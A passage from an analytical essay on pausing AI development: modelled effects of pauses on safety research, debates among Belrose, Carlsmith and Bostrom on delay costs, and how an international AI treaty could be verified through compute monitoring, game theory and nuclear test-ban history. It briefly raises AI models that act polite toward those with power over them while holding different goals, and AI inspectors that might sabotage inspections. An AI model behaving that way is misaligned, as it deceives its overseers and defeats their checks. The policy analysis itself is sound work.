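Productive research and a pause are therefore complements in the top rows and substitutes in the bottom rows, much as in the threshold model. But the pause does as much good in the last row as in the first.

The effect of a pause also depends on what the developer does with the computing power it would have spent on capability research. If it gives all its computing power to customers during the pause, researchers learn only half as fast as usual. If it moves the capability share to safety, they learn more than twice as fast. In that case, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a year's pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, as long as the developer doesn't speed up afterwards to make up for lost time.

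Even a well-used pause may be too short. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a law limiting each company to a 1% existential risk per month. Gan uses a similar limit, and in his model the danger from the final AI would be about 57 times the limit without any safety knowledge. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times to meet it. Even if the developer devoted all its computing power to this work, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17 months.

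The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, which gives the leader 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the leader cannot respect the limit and stay ahead. It would then need the rival to slow down too, so weak safety research can be a reason to want a treaty.

Gan also describes a plan that would work even if research were only 69% as productive as he assumes. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety and then follows its original path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can keep to the original pace with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%. However, customers get no service for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine a company agreeing to that unless a government forced it.

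### Would researchers have anything to study?

In 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI, which Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse. One of them, the AI researcher Nora Belrose, argued that a pause would probably backfire.

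Belrose argued partly that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. Before such models existed, researchers had to theorise about hypothetical machines, and she thinks much of what they produced was wrong and led the field into dead ends that still confuse people. A ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4, the leading model at the time, would have limited researchers to testing their ideas on systems that already behaved fairly well. In terms of Gan's model, she thinks the yield is low when researchers have only weak AI models.

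Daniel Filan objected that some of the early theory was better than that, and that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had described something like the direction that alignment research later took. Others doubted that good behaviour shows much, because a model might be polite to people who have power over it while having different goals. If so, researchers could spend years improving their models' behaviour without learning whether the models are safe.

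Another reply is that stronger models do make better research subjects, so the pause should come later. Alexander calls this a surgical pause. The leading developers would stop just before AI becomes dangerous, and wait for slightly less time than their lead over less careful rivals. If a rival is two years behind, they could pause for almost two years and still be first. But perhaps nobody will know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how long the lead is, so supporters want to be very cautious about both.

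Gan's model can be used to test how much the quality of the research subjects should delay a pause. If the research yield triples between the beginning and end of the takeoff period, the best time for a year's pause is still the beginning, because knowledge gained early protects people at every later stage. If the yield stays constant but half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete as capability rises, the best time is month 2. Waiting makes much difference only if the yield triples and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. The best time is then month 9, and the pause reduces the chance of catastrophe by 48 points instead of 45.

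This weakens the argument for delaying a pause until the last moment, but it doesn't show that a pause in 2023 would have been wise. Gan's takeoff period begins with an AI that can fully automate software engineering, which is far beyond GPT-4. Belrose's objection is a good argument against an early ban on all stronger models, but a much weaker one against a pause after researchers have a powerful system to study.

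Belrose also fears a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends. Chips keep improving in the meantime, a build-up known as a compute overhang, so developers could then train much more powerful models than before. Gradual progress lets researchers find and fix mistakes in each system before the next one arrives, but a jump might not. The assumption about speed in Gan's model therefore matters a great deal. If a jump is no more dangerous than a gradual rise, an overhang can even be helpful. But if a jump deprives researchers of the chance to correct mistakes, they could lose more learning after a pause than they gained during it.

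Belrose also lists two dangers that affect research directly. Developers might move to countries without a pause, where she expects them to take less care over safety. Governments might also require approval for safety research, which would slow it down. The effect of a pause on safety research therefore depends largely on what the pause allows.

### Restraint that lets research continue

Carlsmith would prefer a permanent system that requires a safety case and independent approval for each new level of capability. In the meantime, researchers could keep experimenting on actual AI systems. He thinks it is misleading to imagine restraint as one long pause, after which the race resumes as before.

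This directly addresses the worry that researchers will run out of things to study. It also makes a jump less likely, because the approving body can let capability rise in small steps instead of lifting a ban all at once. Carlsmith wants the body's standards to account for the downsides of waiting. For example, accepting more risk in approved projects might make sense if unapproved ones are catching up.

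A rule that permits some AI research and forbids the rest is harder to understand and police than a total ban, especially since outsiders may find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. Approving new models is also difficult between rival countries, because evaluators may need to see a developer's most valuable secrets to judge whether its next model is safe. If some of those evaluators work for the other side, the secrets will leak. Carlsmith accepts that a complete halt could be worth having if anything else proved too complicated.

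Carlsmith also expects restraint to become harder to maintain over time. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued during a pause, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, because developers would have fewer resources for experiments, but AI that does AI research could speed it up. He guesses that a large coalition of countries could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years. He thinks those years would be the most valuable for alignment research anyway, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

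For the same reason, he puts a lot of weight on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so a pause might need to last a very long time if the problem is hard and they have to solve it without help. Automated researchers could do far more each month, but only if the rules allow capable models and enough computing power to run them. A ban that shut down the best available models would lengthen the time researchers need. But the AI systems doing the research have to be trustworthy, or their results could be worse than useless.

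Automating safety research would change Gan's model. In his main version, safety research depends on its share of computing power, but not on the total. So even though computing power grows eightfold over 18 months at full speed, researchers learn no faster at the end than at the beginning. If AI systems do the research, more computing power means more researchers, so the research should become more productive over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares different versions of the model, and a late delay is worthwhile in some of them, including those in which safety research becomes more productive with capability or computing power. So automation is a better argument for a late pause than the fact that stronger models are more interesting to study.

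Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism, but does not think it gives regulators a number they could rely on.

### Using the time for something else

Not everyone who wants a pause wants alignment researchers to fill it. In their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI propose using the time to make people more intelligent. They think alignment is possible in principle but too hard for even the cleverest people alive today. In 2024, MIRI reported that both men believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. (Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, so his position may be less strict than this.)

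On their view, current research achieves almost nothing, and a longer pause won't help unless somebody else does the work. Others might reach a similar conclusion because they fear alignment research will lead to more capable AI. On either view, research and restraint are no longer complements. Restraint is useful because it gives time for human enhancement, while present-day alignment research is at best a distraction.

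Carlsmith's main reply is that this would take too long. Scientists would have to develop the enhancements and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research with brains that are still slow compared with computers. He expects this to take more than a decade and doubts that governments could sustain a halt for that long. The enhanced researchers would probably have to work on real AI systems eventually, and the same problems of safety and approval would return.

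One possible shortcut is to copy a human brain into a computer accurately enough for the copy to think and want the same things as the original. Such copies could run quickly and in large numbers. Carlsmith thinks this is still far off. But by one 2025 estimate, fewer than 500 people were working on it directly, so a much larger effort could make a big difference. AI could also speed up the work, but then the pause would have to allow people to use advanced AI, which is one of the things a simple halt is meant to avoid.

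He is surely right that giving up alignment research is a bad bet unless you are very confident that it can't work. If a halt ends after three years instead of thirty, human enhancement may have produced nothing, while even modest progress in alignment could be useful. But for someone who is very confident that alignment research can't work, the prospect of a short halt is a reason to work harder to make it last.

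### What delay costs

Even a perfectly managed delay has a downside, because people have to wait for whatever good safe superintelligence could do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive is going to die, and superintelligence might give those who survive its development much longer and better lives. Carlsmith reads Bostrom as finding that even ideal restraint is generally worthwhile for a few years at most, and that it should come once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

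This can be true even if the initial risk of catastrophe is 99%, because the case for waiting depends on how fast the risk falls. A dying patient may prefer a 1% chance of a cure to no chance, and will wait for a better operation only if the odds are improving quickly enough.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He says in a note to the online version that he had also meant to analyse timing from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but left this out because the paper was already so long. He adds that other factors would matter in deciding which timing was best overall. The paper is therefore not a general argument against a long delay, because if future generations matter a great deal, it is worth waiting much longer to make sure they exist.

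Carlsmith repeats the exercise with future generations in mind. He puts the average risk of death for people now alive at 0.75% a year, based on about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. (Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and so uses 2.5%, which Carlsmith thinks is too high.) For civilisation as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

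If the risk from AI is 50% today and halves every two years while developers wait, the best time to go ahead is after about 6 years using Bostrom's death rate, about 9 using Carlsmith's, and about 15 using Carlsmith's rate for civilisation. After 15 years the AI risk is down to 0.3%, and waiting another year would add more risk than the extra research would remove. These figures leave out much of what Bostrom includes, such as the quality of people's lives and their preference for earlier benefits, but they show why Carlsmith criticises campaigners who would keep a pause in place until there is something like proof of safety.

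The background risk is disputed too. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander is much more pessimistic than Carlsmith about a world without advanced AI. He estimates at least a 50% chance that such a world would end in disaster or severe decline within a century, for instance because of biological weapons, and about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world. He still favours short, carefully designed pauses, because he thinks they could make AI much safer without adding much to the other dangers. The background risk could also rise during a pause, since existing AI systems may make it easier to create biological weapons.

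In Gan's example, a one-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 35 percentage points, well above Carlsmith's threshold. If the chance at full speed were only 5%, and the pause reduced the total hazard in the same proportion, the chance would fall to about 2%. That 3-point reduction would still justify waiting a year, even with Bostrom's death rate. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the reduction would be about 0.5 points, and whether to wait would depend on how much weight one gives to future generations.

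## Can technical research make a treaty enforceable?

A country gains little from pausing AI development if a rival overtakes it in the meantime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty written for MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A treaty could commit both countries to stop, but each would want to verify that the other had, and much of the technology for doing so doesn't exist yet. Engineers who develop it could therefore have a large influence on whether a treaty is possible, even if they never work on alignment.

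Promises are a poor substitute for enforcement. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government that breaks a public promise usually damages its reputation. But being the only country with such AI could be worth so much that no ordinary loss of reputation would matter, and a government with good intentions can be replaced by one without them.

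Some American critics think China would cheat from the start. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing likes the idea of AI arms control because American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. This is a good argument against a treaty that relies on trust, but a much weaker one against inspections, which are needed only because countries might cheat.

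### What inspectors would need to check

MIRI's draft treaty limits training runs by the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) they use. It would ban runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the treaty would have prohibited it. Any group of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish training a new model from running an old one.

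The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise keep reducing the computing power that dangerous AI needs. Scher and colleagues use much the same estimate as Carlsmith, that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match the smallest prohibited model with 10^22 operations after a little over four years, and would not have to tell anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

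*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check the work a country declares, confirming that the developer used its chips as claimed and that the resulting models meet the treaty's rules. They also have to rule out undeclared work, both in data centres they know about and in secret ones.

### Watching known data centres

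Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with a treaty. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do. Devices attached to the cables between chips could intercept the data they exchange and compare it with what the owner has declared. Sensors could measure things like power use from outside. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

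The sensors would be part of a process much like an audit. The developer hands over a record of its work, and inspectors rerun parts of it on a small cluster that both sides trust. If they get the same results, the record is probably genuine. They then use the power readings to estimate how much computing the data centre did in total. If the declared work accounts for only 70% of that total, they ask about the other 30%. This requires predicting how much power a given job should use and spotting fake jobs that a developer has designed to pass the check. Baker and colleagues list both as unsolved problems.

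Some researchers who studied how to verify an AI treaty found a plausible answer to every obstacle they could think of, but they expect a determined state to be able to get around the technical methods until research advances substantially. Whistleblower schemes and interviews are available much sooner. How well these work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are to the state.

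Research is making some progress. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector for training that a developer hides among the ordinary work of answering users' requests. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat the same cycle of calculation, so their power use has a regular rhythm. The detector finds this rhythm even when the developer tries to disguise it, and it needs only a power meter outside the chips. Over a long training run, it catches most attempts within a day. The result applies to training in which the chips work in step, so a developer that found an efficient way to train without doing so might escape detection.

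Each side may also distrust a monitoring device that contains the other's processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of a cluster's activity that doesn't require this trust. Inspectors would still need other methods to interpret the evidence, and the proposal covers only clusters they already know about.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, software that classifies what a cluster is doing has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. A tamper-resistant counter inside each chip would provide much better evidence. The H100 chip already counts its own operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and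 an owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure versions, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

If that is right, negotiators who wanted such counters today would have them in the early 2030s at the earliest. Ansari thinks a device that can be tampered with would be good enough, as long as tampering leaves a trace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, already works on this principle.

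In a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", leading figures from all the major AI companies called on the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo argues that, of these tools, verification is the one that would let the US and China slow down without having to trust each other.

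### Finding secret ones

None of this helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the parts of enforcement and ask which would fail first as dangerous AI needs fewer chips. They are fairly optimistic about known facilities, since inspectors can switch off the power if everything else fails. They also think governments could track new chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines it needs. The weak point is finding chips already in circulation.

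Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 H100s, because they need large and distinctive cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 H100s has cooling that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. The figure of 10,000 comes from one open-source study, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that was hiding a site could defeat methods that work on ordinary ones. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden facility with as many as 100,000 H100s.

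The smallest cluster that satellites reliably find is therefore about 600 times larger than the smallest that MIRI wants to control. This gap matters because even 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their nominal speed could complete a prohibited training run in about a month. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million may be impossible to account for. Governments have good reason to start tracking all new chips well before anyone signs a treaty, because this would at least stop the number in unknown hands from growing.

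Research is even easier to hide than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have made about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method would find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret project would eventually want many chips to test which of its ideas work at scale. It would also need people with rare skills. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, which is few enough for governments to monitor.

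He lists 28 possible methods. Some are ready to use, such as interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also work full-time inside AI companies, as they have in American nuclear power plants since 1978. Another promising method is to check all training in known data centres for unfamiliar algorithms. A secret project could still make discoveries, but couldn't use the world's largest clusters to exploit them.

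Scher is unsure how well this would work overall. He guesses that making the research illegal would reduce it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, mostly because people and companies tend to obey the law. The greatest difficulty is again secret data centres. This gets worse if AI learns to do AI research before the treaty begins, because a secret project would no longer need to recruit experts who might talk.

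Some methods on Scher's list depend on alignment research. He would like AI systems to review companies' code and report only violations, so that human inspectors don't see trade secrets. But both governments would have to be confident that the system was competent, couldn't be tricked, and wasn't sabotaging the inspections. Under a related proposal, treaty-following AI, governments would agree to use only AI agents that refuse to help break a treaty. That would make a secret project harder to staff with AI workers, but only if alignment researchers could build agents that reliably refuse and verification researchers could give inspectors a way to tell which agents a government was using.

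### How long could an agreement last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* uses game theory to work out when imperfect monitoring is good enough. In Gan's model, two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable while continuing safety research. One is six months ahead. Each country values survival at 1 and control of the world that AI creates at 4. They share control equally if both pause or both advance, but a country that advances secretly and isn't caught in time gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

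If both countries pause, each can expect 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that cheats successfully can expect 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. By similar calculations, each country can expect 1 in a race, and a country that waits while the other advances can expect 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance alone won't sustain the agreement, as it might in Carlsmith's stag hunt.

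Suppose inspectors catch a cheating country in time with probability p. The other country then restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only 1. On average, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p, which falls below 2.5 once p is more than about 32%. So the monitoring doesn't have to be very good to deter a rational government. But at that threshold, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time, which many people would find hard to accept. Monitoring with a 90% chance of catching it would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating, even at the start of the pause.

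A cheat must be caught before it overtakes its rival. If the follower starts cheating when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up, even though it is only six months behind, because it has made most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. That leaves about half as long to respond as at the start, although the gap in capability looks the same.

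To keep a 32% chance of catching a cheat in half the time, inspectors have to work twice as hard, and both countries have to pay for the extra work. At the start, monitoring costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with a payoff of 1.64, more than the 1 it would get from racing. At month 24, monitoring costs 1.80 and leaves 0.70, so both would rather race. The payoffs from the treaty and from racing are equal at month 18.9.

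| Change to the example | When cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Until month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until at least month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader takes two months to restart | Until month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | Until month 10.9 |
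| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, a secret programme would have too little time to catch up before everyone restarts, so the game no longer applies, but cooperation does not break down. Monitoring therefore protects the whole pause if it is cheap enough, and otherwise the pause never begins. If the example's values are roughly right, research that reduces the cost of inspections could determine whether a pause happens.

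Safety research also helps by making cooperation less dangerous. Gan assumes that the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the treaty requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does, the chance of a catastrophe during cooperation falls from 10% to 6.8%. Each country then has more to lose by breaking the agreement and is willing to pay more for monitoring. The agreement would last longer if inspecting the safety research added less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

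These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, and he says that no evidence guides some of the most important ones. The risks he assumes are also much lower than in his model of AI development, where the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and rises to 80% when two countries race. When he puts the higher risks into the game, the agreement can't work at first. If racing is that dangerous, the leader would rather let a cheating follower win than restart its own programme, and the follower knows it. After about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the leader's threat to restart credible. By then the response window is shrinking, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

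Lowering the risk of catastrophe can make countries less willing to pay for monitoring. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, an agreement is worth so much less that the countries would pay for adequate monitoring only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much. Alignment research can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for a treaty. It helps if it makes cooperation safer or a threat to restart believable, but if it also makes racing fairly safe, governments have less reason to accept inspectors.

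The results for near-equal rivals are also discouraging. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost would make an agreement possible, but by the model's formula it would last only about five months. If the two countries are also equal in capability, one that cheats takes the lead immediately, and the outcome depends on how big a lead it needs to win. No agreement is possible if six months is enough, but cooperation can last until month 12.4 if it needs 12 months.

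The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the United States and China pausing from 2035 to 2040, far longer than most of these examples allow. But a treaty that also limited chip production should last longer, because the response window shrinks as computing power grows. Koopmanschap and Barten list production caps among the measures in MIRI's draft. Gan also suggests restarting earlier, or tightening the detection standard as the pause goes on.

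### The nuclear test ban

Arms controllers have a lot of experience to draw on. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and expects an AI treaty to need a mixture of existing models. The history of nuclear testing is especially relevant because governments paid scientists to solve a verification problem and then had to decide whether to accept the solution.

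In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Soviet Union, the United States and six other countries met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to determine whether a ban on nuclear tests could be monitored. Underground explosions were the hardest to identify, because a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The experts concluded that 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, ten on ships, and inspections of suspicious sites could police a ban on explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Negotiations for a treaty began that October.

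The experts had relied heavily on a single American underground test. Further American tests that autumn suggested that many more earthquakes than expected would be hard to tell from explosions. American physicists then argued that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were looking for a way out, and some of them were. The physicist Edward Teller, who encouraged the work on cavities, was a leading opponent of a ban. But the physics was sound, and an experiment in 1966 confirmed that a cavity greatly weakens the signal.

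The United States also responded with Vela, a research programme that developed satellites to detect explosions in space and transformed seismology, partly by paying for a worldwide network of more than 100 standard seismograph stations. But the American and Soviet governments did not wait for the research to settle the argument about underground tests. By 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets would accept two or three. That summer they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could monitor the others without inspectors, but did not ban underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union later carried out more than a thousand underground tests.

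Seismology helped make agreement possible, because governments banned roughly what they could monitor from a distance. Its gaps also gave them a convenient reason to delay banning other tests. A disagreement over four inspections a year is hard to explain by the limits of seismographs alone, and weapons laboratories on both sides wanted to continue testing. By the 1970s seismologists could distinguish most explosions of any military importance from earthquakes, but governments did not agree to a complete ban until after the Cold War.

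The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, including 170 seismic stations. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, the first of which was smaller than a kiloton. But the treaty has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when opponents argued that small tests could escape detection, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

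AI is harder to monitor than nuclear testing in one important respect. A one-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as much today as it did in 1958, so better instruments steadily made cheating harder. The computing power needed for dangerous AI keeps falling, so detectors must improve just to remain as effective. AI researchers can also learn from the experts' overconfidence. If negotiators build a treaty around a new power meter and somebody then finds a way to fool it, opponents will have an excuse to abandon the treaty. It would be much better to pay people to try to fool the meter before a treaty depends on it.

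### Secrets and political will

Inspectors from a rival country could leak secrets, as could the evaluators in Carlsmith's scheme. Unlike a missile, an AI model can be stolen by copying a file. Baker and colleagues suggest precautions such as analysing sensitive data only on computers that both sides have secured, and monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips. They also worry that monitoring could concentrate power, so they would require several parties to approve before anyone used it to shut down a data centre.

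Gan's model includes the money spent on monitoring but not the harm from the secrets it reveals. Political scientists have argued that this harm is a major reason arms control is rare, because a country that shows enough to prove its compliance may also show its enemy where it is weak. If governments care about this as much as they seem to, monitoring has a bigger downside than in Gan's example, and the agreement would end sooner or never begin. Research on inspections that reveal fewer secrets could therefore be worth at least as much as research on better detection.

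Working together on safety has similar dangers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that joint research can advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They think these risks vary a lot between fields, and that verification methods and shared protocols are suitable areas for cooperation. The equal safety research in Gan's example is less exposed to these risks because each country can do its own work without giving the results to the other.

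Even perfect inspections wouldn't make governments want a treaty. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". MIRI also admits that the political will for its treaty does not exist. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead over China of at least a year and said that he was "not looking to open it up". Trump sees that lead as a reason not to have an agreement, although in Gan's model a long lead makes an agreement easier to enforce, because the leader has more time to respond to cheating.

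Governments can also agree without verification when they are giving up little. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how November's understanding on military AI will work. Neither seems likely to accept a limit on training runs without verification.

NIPP's more basic objection is that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a type of weapon. This is a fair criticism of any plan to control how people use AI. But MIRI's draft counts chips and caps the size of training runs, and it permits most uses of existing models. However, the cap has to keep falling as algorithms improve, a problem that has not arisen with any missile treaty.

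Better verification may make some governments more willing to negotiate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the parties can check compliance. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, similarly think that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. Someone who says "we can't trust them" may be giving a real reason or an excuse, and the surest way to find out is to offer an agreement that doesn't require trust.

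Work on verification can begin without a treaty. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips and needs to know where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reviews ways to check the location, owner and use of exported chips. Some are fairly well established, such as checking whether a customer's stated activities fit its type of business. Others would be new, such as auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. These methods would help the United States enforce its existing rules, and officials would learn which ones work before a treaty depended on them.

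## Do treaties and domestic regulation need each other?

A treaty on AI would bind governments, but companies do most of the work it would restrict. A company usually doesn't have to obey a treaty until its own country has turned the terms into law and given someone the power to enforce them, which can take years. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make their companies comply and to let inspectors into chemical plants. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and international inspectors did not reach American commercial plants until 2000.

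Unlike a treaty, domestic regulation can compel companies at home, but it cannot compel their foreign competitors. For the most dangerous AI, each instrument more or less supplies what the other lacks. But some domestic rules could make things worse unless a rival country adopts them too, while others are worth having whatever the rival does.

### Turning a treaty into law

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty obliges each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" so that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must apply its principles to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, a party can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate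 measures", and must declare which it has chosen.

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records declarations on how parties will apply the treaty to companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the principles only through its AI Act and other existing EU law, according to its decision approving the treaty, which EU Monitor reproduces. The treaty therefore seems to give European companies no new duties. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, from the advocacy group CAIDP.

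The treaty also leaves out national defence, lets members exempt activities that protect their national security, and excludes most research on systems not yet available for use. It would hardly affect the training of a dangerous model before release.

By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, in May. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories ratified in December, a three-month waiting period would delay the start until April 2027.

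The first party to ratify already had a law that does what the treaty asks, which probably made ratification easier because it had little left to change. But a treaty that is easy to ratify for this reason may have little effect.

A treaty with real limits on AI development would require far more of national regulators. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that each country set up a regulator independent enough from politicians to shut down training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. Some critics doubt that China could have such a body. Its regulators work within a system the Communist Party controls, and may struggle to enforce a rule against a company the leadership wants to succeed.

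Local officials may be another obstacle, since the Party rewards them for growth and investment. When the central government tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI company that brings a province jobs and prestige might expect similar protection.

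These critics think a treaty with China could still work, but they would rely less on regulators' independence and more on their competence and on outside checks. China's nuclear regulators are not independent of the Party either, but international inspectors work alongside them, and by most accounts the industry is well regulated. A treaty could require results that inspectors can verify and let each country choose the institutions that produce them.

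### Rules that a rival ignores

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, give three reasons why researchers recommend international agreements over domestic regulation alone. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require several countries. Harm from AI can cross borders. Competition between states could also lead them to neglect safety.

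The last of these has a surprising consequence in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan also uses his model to compare domestic rules in the leading country while the same rival as in the agreement game races at full speed. The rival is six months behind and learns about safety half as fast. He assumes that the danger ends when either country reaches the highest level of AI, for instance because the winner can then stop the loser's AI from doing harm.

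| Rule in the leading country | Catastrophe from the leader's AI | Catastrophe from the rival's AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 49% | 47% | 97% |
| Research only with outdated models | 51% | 36% | 87% |
| 12-month pause, all computing power to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% |
| 25% of computing power to safety, taken from customers | 41% | 16% | 57% |
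| 25% to safety, only 5% to capability research | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| 12-month pause, capability share moved to safety | 19% | 10% | 29% |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

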